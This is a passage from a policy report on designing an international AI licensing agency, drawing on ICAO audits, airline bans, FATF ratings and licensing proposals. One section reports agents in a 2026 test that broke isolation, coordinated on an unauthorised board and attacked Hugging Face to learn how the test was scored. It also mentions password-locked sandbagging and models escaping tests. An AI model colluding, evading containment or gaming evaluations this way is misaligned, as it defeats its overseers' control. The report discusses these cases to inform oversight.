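The formula gives every question the same weight, which can hide a serious failure. Of the 143 airport questions, only nine concern the resolution of safety issues. A regulator that failed all nine and passed everything else would score 93.7 per cent, more than India or Japan scored for airports. In practice it would probably fail some other questions too. ICAO has tried to make such weaknesses easier to see by calculating separate scores for elements 6 to 8 and for "priority" questions, which have a significant effect on operational safety.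 An AI agency could go further and require a minimum score in each element, so that an excellent statute could not make up for never enforcing a decision.

### The average and the spread

The worldwide average for overall oversight was 62.47 per cent in 2014. ICAO's *Safety Monitoring* gives 66.30 per cent for 185 states in 2018, and ICAO announced an average of 69 per cent for 2025 with its safety report in July 2026. The average member still fails nearly a third of the questions that apply to it.

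Scores also vary widely around the average. According to a poster from ICAO (2025), 86 member states score 75 per cent or more. If ICAO admitted only those states, it would exclude more than half of the states it has audited. The average score for resolving safety issues is 36 per cent in western and central Africa, compared with 70 per cent in ICAO's European and North Atlantic region. Airport scores in Asia and the Pacific range from 0.93 per cent in Micronesia to 100 per cent in Singapore.

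Some of these scores are very old. In April 2026, Micronesia's score still came from a 2010 audit, South Korea's 98.25 per cent from 2008 and Brunei's 80.17 per cent from 2007. As of July 2026, ICAO was considering a time limit on audit results but had not decided on one. An AI agency could hardly rely on results that old, since nobody had trained anything like a frontier model in 2007.

A state's audit score can quickly become misleading. ICAO compared the latest audit with the one before it in 89 cases between 2014 and 2024. The score rose in 50 of them, by an average of 20.76 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.34 points. The average change was a gain of 4.94 points, and ICAO takes the results as a sign that states tend to improve with every new audit, but 44 per cent of the repeat audits produced a lower score. Changes to the questions may partly explain the lower scores. Even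 so, if an agency certified states once and never audited them again, many of its certificates would no longer describe the regulator accurately.

A validation mission is more likely than a full audit to produce a favourable result, because ICAO sets the mission's scope according to the state's progress on earlier findings. Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that the country scored 70.12 per cent in its 2023 audit and 91.45 per cent after a validation mission in April 2026. The increase may well reflect real reform, but the mission did not reassess everything the regulator does.

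### Membership without a test

A state joins ICAO by ratifying the Chicago Convention or, if it did not sign in 1944, by adhering to it. Neither step involves examining the state's regulator, so Micronesia belongs to ICAO on the same terms as Singapore. At the end of 2024, Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen were all members although ICAO had never audited them.

Poor safety oversight is not a ground for expelling or suspending a member of ICAO, or for taking away its vote. Article 93 *bis* of the convention, which covers expulsion and suspension, concerns governments that the United Nations has expelled or wants kept out of its agencies. A state can lose its vote if it defies a ruling in a dispute. ICAO's audits therefore examine how well members perform a continuing duty, and the closest thing to a certificate is the recognition that other states give to a member's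 licences under Article 33.

The serious consequences come from other states. A scheduled airline needs permission from every country it flies to, and a government that distrusts the airline's home regulator can refuse permission.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed foreign regulators since 1992 through its International Aviation Safety Assessment programme. It puts a country in Category 1 if the regulator meets ICAO's standards and in Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing US routes, under closer inspection, but cannot add new ones. US airlines also may not sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers. Failing the FAA's assessment therefore carries a commercial penalty, whereas ICAO gives a percentage score and lets governments decide how much weakness to accept.

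The European Union goes further and bans airlines from its airspace. Its air safety list, which dates from 2006, can name a single airline or every airline a country has certified. Passport News (2026) reports that the update of 9 June 2026 left 154 airlines completely banned, down from 169 a year earlier. In that update, the EU removed Kyrgyzstan from the list after almost 20 years. Kyrgyzstan was a member of ICAO throughout, with the same vote as the countries that banned its airlines.

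### Thailand's downgrade

Thailand's score of 84.62 per cent looks more impressive given its record ten years earlier. ICAO audited the country's Department of Civil Aviation in January 2015 and found serious shortcomings. Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand* reports that the country met only 21 of 100 criteria, and that ICAO declared a Significant Safety Concern on 18 June 2015 after the department failed to deal adequately with the problems.

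Japan had already stopped Thai airlines from adding flights in March, and South Korea had taken similar steps, so several carriers had to cancel planned services. The FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 on 1 December, which prevented Thai airlines from opening new US routes. This had little immediate effect on flights because Thai Airways had ended its last US route in October. The EU also reviewed Thailand's regulator in December and decided not to ban any Thai airlines.

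Thailand replaced the department with a new authority and required its international airlines to requalify for their operating certificates. ICAO lifted its concern in October 2017. The FAA did not restore Category 1 until April 2025, more than nine years after the downgrade.

The pressure seems to have worked, since Thailand rebuilt its regulator, although it is hard to say how much of this was due to ICAO and how much to the lost routes. Foreign governments also made their own decisions, which differed in severity and timing. Trager and colleagues suggest an optional rule on trade restrictions that would take this freedom away from certified states, and the aviation case does not show whether such a rule would work.

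### Do better audits mean fewer accidents?

ICAO's *Internal Audit Report on the Aviation Safety Audit Process*, part of its 2021 work plan, found that the programme's procedures were well designed and effectively implemented. This finding is about how ICAO runs its audits, and it is harder to establish whether the audits make flying safer.

ICAO's main evidence is a comparison over time. ICAO took the lowest yearly rate of fatal accidents between 1975 and 1999 and calculated how many accidents that rate would have produced with each year's traffic up to 2024. It then compared this projection with the actual number, which fell over the period even as traffic grew. Using the lowest rate was cautious, since an average rate would have produced a larger gap. But there is no comparison group of countries that went without audits. Aircraft and navigation equipment improved over the same years,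 and ICAO credits technology and other measures along with the audits. The programme also began after a bad period, so some recovery might have followed anyway.

A stronger test would be whether states with higher scores later have fewer accidents than states with lower ones. But fatal accidents are now too rare to be much evidence about a single country. There were four in 2025 among 38 million flights, or 0.11 per million departures. At that rate, a country with 200,000 departures a year would expect one about every 45 years, or one every 19 years at the 2024 rate of 0.27. Its regulator could deteriorate badly long before the decline showed in the accident record.

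Counting all accidents makes differences in accident rates easier to detect, because there were 85 accidents in 2025, or 2.2 per million departures. Suppose low-scoring states together have 2 million departures a year. At the world rate, they would have about 44 accidents in a decade. If their true rate were double that, they would have about 88, and the difference would be obvious, but a rate only a fifth higher would produce about 53, which could easily be chance.

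Researchers would also have to separate the effect of oversight from that of national wealth, since poorer countries tend to have older aircraft and worse-equipped airports as well as weaker regulators. They would need to decide which state's score to use for each crash, because one state may supervise the airline, another the airport, and a third the air traffic controllers.

ICAO's comparison makes it plausible that the audits have helped, but it cannot show how much safer a country becomes when its score rises by ten points. A high score is also weak evidence that any particular decision is sound, as the American regulator's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX showed. An AI agency would start with less evidence than ICAO has, because it would have no established accident rate to check its scores against.

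### The case for an "ICAO for AI"

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said on 17 September 2026 that AI may eventually need a safety regime like aviation's, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*. One attraction of this model is that foreign inspectors could stay out of AI laboratories.

Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, told the newspaper that people accept new technology more readily when they trust someone to manage its risks. He also recommends investigating accidents as aviation does, to learn what happened and prevent a repetition, without assigning blame or liability. This approach could be useful for AI whether or not states adopt the entry condition, because a developer that expects a report to be used against it has a strong reason to keep quiet about a near miss.

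The Chicago conference agreed on common technical rules even though the United States and Britain never settled their argument over airline competition. The United States wanted open competition, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. Governments went on to trade landing rights mostly through bilateral deals. An AI conference might likewise agree on testing and incident reports without settling who may buy advanced chips.

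An agreement that excluded chips and market access would lose the reward that Trager and colleagues and Belfield both rely on. Aviation had the same problem until the FAA and the EU began restricting access to their own markets as a penalty.

Supporters also hope that AI can move faster than aviation did. Jonathan Zhang, president of the Singapore AI Association, argues that "we already know what the destination looks like", meaning safety assurance that people trust internationally and can verify independently. He thinks real alignment on global rules is achievable within this decade. In 2023, Trager and colleagues wanted states to agree on the structure of the new regime within six months of a summit, starting with a small group if necessary and adding others later. An institution can certainly be set up in less time than ICAO took to begin compulsory audits. But even if states agree that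 safety assurance should be verifiable, the hard part is still working out how to verify it for frontier models.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Because an aircraft has to land somewhere, the receiving state can refuse it permission, and officials can see whether it arrives anyway. A model, by contrast, can reach users in another country as data, through an online service or as a file of weights. Varland could order its internet providers and payment companies to block a foreign service, and a developer that wanted Varland's customers might then accept better regulation at home. But Varland could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

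A model could also do harm without any attempt to enter Varland's market. The Hugging Face incident, for example, began in a test, before there was any product to ban. An unsafe airline, by contrast, mostly endangers the people who fly with it or live under its routes, so a ban removes much of the risk to the country that imposes it. Advanced chips are more like aircraft than models are, because somebody has to ship them and install them in a building. That favours Belfield's chip agreement over a market ban for putting pressure on a state that does not mind losing AI customers abroad.

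Aviation's standards also draw on decades of investigations into why aircraft crash, and the protocol questions are based on those standards. When an ICAO auditor marks a regulator "satisfactory", there is reason to believe that the underlying rule prevents accidents. An auditor of AI regulators could establish that Varland's authority applied the agency's tests to every licensed model, but nobody yet knows how much passing those tests reduces the risk of a catastrophe. Shahidi replies that governments should not wait for a disaster before building safety institutions. That is reasonable, but it means the agency's early standards would contain a good deal of guesswork and need frequent revision.

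ICAO revises its audit questions slowly. It followed the 2020 edition with a new one in 2024, and gave states more than eight months to prepare for it. A compute threshold revised only every four years could become badly outdated, given the drop in training costs that Ho and colleagues cite.

The largest difference between aviation and AI may be how far the great powers agree on safety. Alan Tan, who teaches aviation law at the National University of Singapore, told The Straits Times that "no one disputes the need for rigorous aircraft safety", whereas there is little agreement on how much priority safety should have in AI. President Trump has rejected calls to slow AI development, arguing that China could overtake the United States, and China has warned against "fearmongering". Tan expects that these two countries will have to develop the safeguards first, and that a UN treaty and an agency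 like ICAO will bring in the others "in time". In 1944, American and British negotiators disagreed about who should profit from air travel, but both wanted it to be safe. A government has much less reason to enforce a licensing rule if it thinks the rule mainly helps its rival.

An AI agency's job would be easier than ICAO's in that it would have fewer countries to audit. ICAO has to cover 193 states, because almost every country has airports and most have airlines. Far fewer have a frontier developer or a data centre large enough to train a frontier model. If there were 15 such countries, an agency able to complete as many audits as ICAO did in 2025 could audit all of them every year.

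## Deciding what the national authority must be able to do

ICAO can ask a national regulator up to 790 questions because the annexes to the aviation treaty set out in detail what the regulator has to do. An AI agency would start without such annexes. If its entry condition required only "a competent licensing authority", any applicant could claim to have one, and the examiners would have no standard to check the claim against. The condition therefore has to specify which activities need a licence, how the authority handles applications, and what powers, budget and protection from interference it must have.

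### Three licences

Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds of licence, which would impose different duties. Before training a model above the trigger (their example is 10²⁴ FLOP), a firm would tell the regulator what data, hardware and training procedure it planned to use, and the firm or a third party would assess the risks. The regulator would need the technical means to check that the run took place on the declared hardware. After release, it would still control who may use the model, require security against copying the weights, and restrict fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model and can remove its safeguards.

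The firm itself would need a second licence once it trained models with more than a certain amount of compute, though Trager and colleagues do not say how much. To get it, the firm would have to show that its systems were secure, that it followed official guidance on sharing models and that it had obeyed the rules in the past.

The third licence is for data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. The operator would have to account for every such chip it bought, protect the models on its machines from hackers, and report customers who trained frontier models or used them for high-risk purposes. It could not provide computing power to an unlicensed firm or for an unlicensed project.

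The licences overlap because each covers a gap in the others. A firm that trained 20 models with 9 × 10²³ FLOP each would never need a model licence, although it would have used 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in all. The national authority could catch this through the firm's own licence. A firm that lied about the size of a run would also have to persuade the data centre's operator to falsify its records and risk losing its licence.

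Developers could still avoid licensing by splitting a run across data centres. At the rate per chip used earlier, five linked data centres with 900 chips each could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a week, and none of them would need a licence. In a footnote, Trager and colleagues suggest measuring a data centre's capacity in FLOP per second and taking account of the distance and connections between sites. A treaty should include this in its main text, since splitting a run is one of the first things an evasive developer would try.

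Complying with rules at every stage also costs money, and large firms can afford this more easily than small ones. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that an overly complex licensing regime could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies. High triggers reduce this risk by exempting most small firms, at least until training becomes cheaper.

### One application from filing to revocation

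*Certified Safe* (2024) describes the licensing procedure in more detail. It is a design for an imaginary American regulator, adapted from how the FAA certifies new types of aircraft. The design requires two main approvals, one before training and one before release.

Suppose Varland adopts this procedure and its developer plans to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens of text. The training run would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just above the trigger of 10²⁶ in *Certified Safe*. With 50,000 chips, it would last about ten weeks.

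The developer first discusses its plans informally with the authority and then files a report of how much compute it intends to use. Because that amount is above the trigger, the authority appoints a board of its own inspectors and independent experts. The developer then submits the full application, which describes the model and its training data, the timetable, the safety measures and the data centre's security.

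The application must also forecast what the model will be able to do at various points during training. Developers can test the intermediate versions they save, called checkpoints. They can also estimate performance in advance with scaling laws, which are formulas that relate performance to compute and are fitted to earlier models. The board examines these estimates closely because the required precautions depend on them. Developers have some reason to forecast honestly, since overestimating the model's capabilities means paying for security they don't need, and underestimating them may get the run interrupted.

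The board then checks security. The more capable the model is forecast to be, the stronger the attackers the data centre must be able to keep out, up to the intelligence service of a large state. The authority can certify a data centre in advance for models up to a given capability level, which saves time on later applications.

If the board is satisfied, it issues a training authorisation that names the permitted compute, data centres and precautions. The law must specify what happens if the board does not answer. Under the American drug law of 1938, the regulator had 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug, and a manufacturer that heard nothing could start selling. Congress ended this automatic approval in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. If an AI law approved applications automatically after a similar deadline, a developer could start training just by notifying the authority whenever it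 was too short of staff to reply in time.

During training, inspectors visit the site and the developer tests the checkpoints. If the results fall outside the forecast range, the developer has to revise its forecast and perhaps improve its security. The board can also pause the run. *Certified Safe* gives the example of a model that matches the best existing systems a third of the way through training and is still improving fast. For Varland, that would be a little more than three weeks in, so a board that met monthly might miss it.

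During training, the authority and the developer agree on a list of requirements for release and a test for each. After training, the developer carries out the tests, and the authority repeats a sample of them without revealing in advance which ones. The authority needs full access to the model, including the weights, to do this. If the model fails, the developer can change it and have it tested again, or apply for a narrower release, for example to selected customers only. The final certificate lists the permitted uses, and all others are illegal.

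The developer must keep testing the model after release and report incidents. The authority can inspect the developer, fine it, and suspend or revoke the certificate. Revocation works if the model runs on the developer's computers, because the developer can switch it off. If the developer has published the weights, other people will keep their copies, so the authority should treat permission to publish them as a decision it cannot reverse.

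The list of requirements is the weakest part of the procedure. American aviation rules are very specific. One requires emergency lighting to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, and the Airbus A380 had to meet 32 special conditions on top of the standard ones. *Certified Safe* concedes that nobody can yet write an equally reliable list for AI or devise a convincing test for every item on it, and counts both among the problems that could defeat the scheme. The agency's examiners could therefore confirm that Varland's authority had followed the procedure, but would find it much harder to judge whether its decision was right.

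### What should trigger the licence

The choice of threshold decides whether many ordinary projects need a licence at all. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

FLOP = 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴.

This run needs a licence if the threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP but not 10²⁵. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in April 2024, has roughly these dimensions and is now far behind the best systems. The lower threshold would therefore give the authority a lot of work on models that hardly count as frontier AI.

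A higher threshold would reduce this work, but better algorithms would gradually weaken it. *Certified Safe* cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If *C* is the compute a model needs today, an equally good model will need

*C* × 2^(−*t*/8)

after *t* months. After 22 months, a developer could match the 70-billion-parameter model with about 9.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and would not need a licence under either threshold.

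Chips also become cheaper. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, the two trends together halve the cost of a given capability about every six months, since 1/8 + 1/24 = 1/6. According to projections quoted in *Certified Safe*, a model that cost more than $150 million in 2024 would cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. The authority would have to keep lowering its threshold to cover dangerous models, but it would eventually have to license everyone who owned a few chips. It could set several thresholds instead, requiring a simple report at the lowest and the full procedure only at the highest.

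Reinforcement learning causes a different problem. In this kind of training, the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. The usual formula counts only the text in the original training data. For each parameter, the model needs about two FLOP to write a token and another six to learn from it. If the 70-billion-parameter model wrote 10 trillion tokens of attempts and learned from all of them, this would add

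8 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The total would then be 1.19 × 10²⁵, which is above the higher threshold. A developer that reported only the first stage would appear to be well below it. The law should therefore count the compute from every stage of training, including the compute used to train someone else's model if the developer started from it.

No training threshold can count inference compute, the computation used to run a model after it is trained. Users can often get better answers by letting a model reason for longer or by running it many times on the same problem. If the 70-billion-parameter model generated 10 million tokens about one difficult problem, it would use 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used to train it. An old model can therefore become more capable without a new training run for the authority to license.

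The alternative is to tie the licence to what a model can do. ControlAI would have the regulator enforce some prohibitions regardless of the model's size. For example, an AI system could not leave its designated environment, and it could not enter outside networks, even with permission, if the regulator considered this unsafe. Developers also could not develop a system without a robust argument that its worrying capabilities were under control. These rules would cover small models that are dangerous, but some are hard to apply as written. Taken literally, a ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems would stop developers from using a model to write code for its successor, which they routinely do.

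Nobody can test a capability before the model exists, but the forecasts in *Certified Safe* partly solve this, because a developer could be required to get a licence as soon as it expects its model to have a dangerous capability. The authority would need to be able to challenge forecasts that understate a model's capabilities. *Certified Safe* also lets the regulator review training runs slightly below the threshold, or much smaller ones with an unusual design.

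A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, suggests basing regulation on the developer instead of the individual model. Regulation might begin when a firm's yearly spending on AI research, or its total compute use, reached a certain level. The firm could not escape regulation by splitting its work into small training runs, and the rules could cover activities unrelated to any particular model, such as guarding secret algorithms or watching for sabotage by employees. However, the rules would miss a small firm that had found a much cheaper training method, or a group that had stolen a model.

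A treaty could require a licence whenever any one of these triggers applied, since none is good enough alone. The compute threshold would catch most large training runs early, the developer's yearly total would catch runs split into smaller ones, and the capability test would catch small but dangerous models. The agency should be able to change the numbers without amending the treaty, as ICAO does with its technical standards.

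### Training, testing and internal use

A law that licensed only a model's release would not restrict the developer before then. Thieves could steal the weights before the authority had seen the model, and employees could use it for months inside the company. Some models may never go on public sale, because the developer earns more by using them in its own research.

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face during a test. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published a brief independent investigation in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI says it did not establish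 that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. A training licence would help in such a case only if it required the developer to test the barriers beforehand, keep activity logs where the agents could not reach them, and alert the authority within hours of a breach.

Internal use is also the easiest kind to hide. A developer could copy a model at the end of a supervised run and give it to its engineers without telling anyone. It could also show the authority one model and use another, or train a model to perform poorly in tests unless somebody enters a password. *Certified Safe* compares this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which 11 million cars had devices that reduced emissions only in the laboratory. Volkswagen's deception ended when an employee disobeyed his supervisors and told the regulators. To join the agency, a state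 should therefore have to give legal protection, and perhaps a reward, to employees who report violations, since inspectors may have no other way to learn of a secret model.

### Other powers, money and staff

Article 7 of the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each party to have national safety rules, a licensing system that prohibits unlicensed operation, a system of inspection, and enforcement that includes suspending and revoking licences. An AI treaty would need more detail, partly because a training run can be over in weeks.

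| Power or resource | Minimum the law should provide | Evidence an examiner could request |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Unannounced entry to developers and data centres, with access to logs, chip records and models | Reports of surprise visits |
| Stopping a run | An order that takes effect at once and continues during any appeal | The result of a drill at a working data centre |
| Penalties | Fines, loss of licences, and prosecution for deliberate unlicensed training | Past decisions, and proof that firms paid |
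| Protection of secrets | Vetted staff, secure systems and punishment for leaks | An independent attempt to break in |
| Budget | Secure funding for several years | Accounts, and the source of each payment |
| Staff | Enough experts to repeat a developer's important tests | Tests that the authority carried out itself |

The authority should be able to order the data centre's operator, as well as the developer, to stop a run, because the operator can cut off the computing power even if the developer objects or cannot control the model.

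Fines alone may not deter a developer that expects to make a fortune. Suppose an unlicensed training run would earn it $2 billion, and the authority had a one-in-four chance of discovering the run. Only a fine above $8 billion would make the run unprofitable on average. By comparison, Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay a little over $2.5 billion to settle the charge that it had defrauded the FAA over the 737 MAX. The *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* from AI:FAR, a University of Cambridge research programme, therefore includes criminal liability for training very high-risk models without a licence, and the capacity to find and prosecute offenders, possibly through the police or security services.

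Losing access to future licences may worry a developer more than a fine would. *Certified Safe* points out that new frontier models overtake old ones so quickly that a firm facing slower approvals would soon fall behind its competitors. This threat is weaker when a firm believes one secret project will put it permanently ahead.

An authority with full access to every licensed model would be an attractive target for spies. It can reduce the risk by examining the weights on the developer's premises, keeping no copy, and letting only a few staff see the most valuable information. An applicant state that could not protect its government networks would have trouble meeting this part of the condition, however good its law was.

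Existing regulators give some idea of what a national AI authority would cost. The US Food and Drug Administration spent about $4.6 billion on the safety of medical products in 2024, but it oversees some 30,000 products and 40,000 facilities, far more than an AI authority would. The FAA's certification service, whose work is closer to that of an AI authority, employs more than 1,400 engineers, test pilots and other experts. Recruitment may be harder than funding. *Certified Safe* cites a 2020 survey in which only about 5 per cent of people with doctorates in AI worked for government.

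ControlAI suggests that regulated companies could fund the regulator through fees, which already cover slightly more than half of the American medical-safety budget. This might work in the United States, but Varland has only one frontier developer. If that firm paid most of the authority's budget, refusing it a license might endanger the inspectors' jobs. To avoid this, Varland could direct the fees to the general treasury and have parliament fix the authority's budget for several years.

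### Government and military projects

Trager and colleagues exclude military and intelligence projects partly because arms control is slow and often fails, and partly because they expect the serious risks to appear first in private companies. They cite estimates that American firms invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022 and the federal government about $3 billion. They also expect armed forces to benefit from civilian rules, because military systems use much of the same technology.

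These are good reasons to regulate companies first, but they do not make a military model safer. It could escape from a test or be stolen, just as a commercial one could. A large exemption would also give developers a reason to seek defence contracts. If Varland's army paid for part of a training run, the developer might claim that the whole project was exempt and sell the model to the public.

If licensing covered all military work, the main powers would probably stay out of the agency, since none of them is likely to let foreign examiners ask how its intelligence service trains models. A narrow exemption might be acceptable. It could apply to a specific project rather than to the firm or data centre carrying it out, and could require a minister's written approval. Other government projects, such as a model for the health service, would need an ordinary licence, as would a military model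 before any civilian used it. The data centre would still report its total number of chips, so that an examiner could at least see how much of a country's capacity was outside the licensing system.

A state could also set up a separate authority for its secret projects, with security-cleared staff and the same power to stop a run. Foreign examiners could learn little about how well it worked, but they could confirm that it existed in law and was not under the command of the officers who ran the projects. They would know less if secret projects were completely exempt.

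### How independent must the authority be?

ControlAI proposes different kinds of regulator for different countries. In its American plan, the regulator would be an agency outside the Commerce Department, run by commissioners with staggered terms. The president would nominate them and the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. In its British plan, the regulator would also be "independent", but would come under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for helping the AI industry grow. Under an entry condition that required only independence, both regulators might qualify, or only the American one.

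The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends separating the regulator from the testing body, with Britain's AI Security Institute remaining an independent technical body without regulatory powers. Separation might make developers more willing to cooperate with the institute's researchers, but the authority would depend on another body for much of its expertise. The entry condition could let states either combine or separate the two, as long as the authority had a legal right to the test results.

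Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each party to have a regulatory body with "adequate authority, competence and financial and human resources". Each party must also ensure an "effective separation" between this body's functions and those of any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy, but the body need not be independent of the government as a whole. An equivalent rule for AI would forbid a ministry for AI investment from running the licensing authority, but would allow the authority to belong to another ministry.

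Even this modest rule is easy to break. Japan joined the convention in the 1990s, yet its nuclear regulator remained part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The government separated them only in 2012, after the Fukushima accident. The convention relies on periodic reviews by the other parties, which had not forced Japan to change. Article 8 also binds states only once they have joined, so the other parties could not have kept Japan out until it complied.

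ControlAI's longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, goes beyond Article 8 by calling for national regulators to have adequate independence from political decision-making. China could hardly satisfy this, because the Communist Party leads the ministries, the regulators and the courts. An official who stopped a project the leadership wanted would have nobody to appeal to. A treaty that required political independence would therefore exclude one of the two countries that matter most, or encourage its government to create an authority that was independent only on paper.

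China's experience gives this objection some weight. A separate electricity regulator, created in 2003, never gained control over prices from the state planning commission, and the government dissolved it ten years later. In November 2020, financial regulators stopped the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before it was due, shortly after its founder had criticised them in public. This was strong enforcement, but the timing suggests that it was partly political. An AI regulator might likewise be strict with a company that had fallen out of favour and lenient with one the leadership regarded as a national champion.

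Another difficulty is that provincial officials want growth and investment, and may protect a successful AI company from inspectors sent by the capital. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, some officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. Enforcement improved when the central government sent its own inspection teams. Stronger political control from above helped in this case, which is evidence against treating independence from politics as the test of a good regulator.

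Some argue that an international agency could accept a national regulator that is competent but not independent, as long as outsiders could verify its competence. They point to China's nuclear industry. The National Nuclear Safety Administration, which licenses and inspects reactors, belongs to the environment ministry, while a different body promotes nuclear energy. Both answer to the Communist Party, but by most accounts the regulator is technically capable and the industry has a good safety record. China has opened some civilian facilities to IAEA inspectors and invited international experts to review the regulator in 2010 and 2016.

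This is a reasonable argument against making political independence an absolute requirement, but the agency also needs to know what a government will let a competent authority do. Excellent engineers can write an accurate report on a dangerous model and then be ordered to approve it. China's leaders have strong reasons of their own to avoid a reactor accident on Chinese territory, but they might accept more risk in AI to keep up with the United States. We therefore cannot infer from the nuclear regulator's success how an AI regulator would fare.

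The foreign checks on China's nuclear industry also reveal less than the comparison implies. IAEA inspectors verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material, not that reactors are safe. The expert reviews did examine the safety regulator, but China chose to invite them. More seriously, outside verification is supposed to make up for the missing independence, but the firewall that Trager and colleagues propose would prevent much of that verification.

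Democracies have this problem too. The order to Anthropic in June 2026 came from a member of the president's cabinet, not from an independent regulator. To test applicants fairly, the agency would ask them all the same questions. Can a minister overrule a refusal, and if so, must the minister do it in writing and inform the agency? Can the government dismiss the head of the authority because of a single decision? Has the authority ever stopped a project that the government supported? China and the United States could both answer these questions without changing their constitutions. But a new authority would have no record on which to answer the last one, and a government could hide its interference by giving instructions over the telephone instead of in writing.

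## Judging whether a different national system is equivalent

Varland might regulate data centres instead of licensing developers. It could forbid them to supply computing power for any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP until the national authority has approved the run. Developers would not need a licence, but no run that large could lawfully start in Varland without approval.

A treaty that required developers to hold a licence would reject this system. If the treaty required only equivalent protection, someone would have to decide whether the differences mattered. One of them does, because a Varland firm could rent chips abroad without approval at home.

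### Laws, institutions and results

The quickest way to compare two systems is to check the applicant's statute against the agency's standard clause by clause, because the documents are public and nobody has to visit a laboratory. An examiner would probably notice the gap for chips rented abroad, but would not learn whether the authority applies its law. This method also favours familiar designs, since an examiner from a country that licenses developers may mark Varland down just for regulating through data centres instead.

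The agency can also check the institution by counting inspectors, reading the accounts and asking who can dismiss the head of the authority. These checks would expose an office with a good statute and no staff, but not a well-funded authority under orders to approve everything. Staff numbers can also make a small but competent authority look bad, even though a country with one developer may not need a large one.

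Measuring a national system's results is the most direct way to judge whether it serves the treaty's purpose. But results take years to accumulate, and a state that has never hosted a large training run has none. A clean record is also ambiguous, because the regulator may be effective, may have been lucky, or may not be looking for violations.

### How FATF rates laws and results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has the most developed method for combining these comparisons. In its current round of evaluations, assessors give each country 40 ratings for its laws and institutions ("technical compliance") and 11 for its results ("effectiveness") (FATF 2022).

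| Technical compliance, for each recommendation | Effectiveness, for each outcome |
|---|---|
| Compliant: no shortcomings | High: minor improvements needed |
| Largely compliant: only minor shortcomings | Substantial: moderate improvements needed |
| Partially compliant: moderate shortcomings | Moderate: major improvements needed |
| Non-compliant: major shortcomings | Low: fundamental improvements needed |

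For technical compliance, assessors break each recommendation into numbered criteria and decide whether the country meets each one fully, mostly, partly or not at all. They weigh each criterion by how much it matters in that country, and one serious deficiency can justify the lowest rating even if the country meets all the other criteria. They count only laws in force by the end of their visit, not bills.

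Assessing effectiveness requires more judgement. One outcome the assessors rate is whether the authorities investigate money laundering, prosecute offenders and punish them. A country with good detectives will not earn a high rating if its prosecutors drop their cases. The assessors work through a set of "core issues" for each outcome, using statistics, case files and other evidence from the country, but FATF warns them that large numbers prove little by themselves. An AI examiner should treat a count of refused licences with the same caution. As with ICAO, the burden of proof is on the country, so without evidence the assessors have to conclude that the system is ineffective.

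FATF aims to protect the financial system and the wider economy from criminal and terrorist money, but its assessors do not try to measure that protection directly. The "outcomes" they assess are steps towards it, such as supervisors acting on what they find. An AI agency would also have to assess intermediate steps, because it could not reasonably wait for catastrophes to find out which regulators were bad.

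FATF lets countries implement its recommendations in ways that suit their own legal systems, and assessors should not be unduly influenced by how their own countries' systems work. In exceptional cases, a country with poor technical ratings can still receive credit for effectiveness, for example because it uses compensating measures that FATF does not require, but the assessors must justify the decision in detail. A similar clause in an AI treaty would let Varland argue for its data-centre approvals, but Varland would have to prove that they work.

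### How far laws and results diverge

In a review of 120 jurisdictions, FATF (2022) found that 76 per cent had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but only 10 per cent had effective supervision of banks and other regulated businesses. For rules that reveal who really owns a company, 52 per cent had adequate laws and 9 per cent achieved substantial results. FATF complained that many countries take a "tick box" approach, adopting laws without paying attention to what those laws achieve.

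Part of this gap arises because FATF updated the technical ratings, where possible, as countries fixed their laws, but took the effectiveness ratings from the original evaluations, some of them years old. The same lag may help explain why Pakistan, according to Dawn, complied with 38 of the 40 recommendations while its effectiveness was still rated low on 10 of the 11 outcomes.

The ratings in the current round are a better test, because assessors have judged laws and results in the same evaluation. The table counts the favourable ratings (the top two levels on each scale) that FATF (2026) had published by 26 May.

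| Country | Favourable technical ratings, out of 40 | Favourable effectiveness ratings, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 39 | 10 |
| Italy | 36 | 8 |
| Serbia | 36 | 7 |
| Singapore | 38 | 7 |
| Malaysia | 40 | 6 |
| Austria | 39 | 3 |
| Belgium | 33 | 2 |

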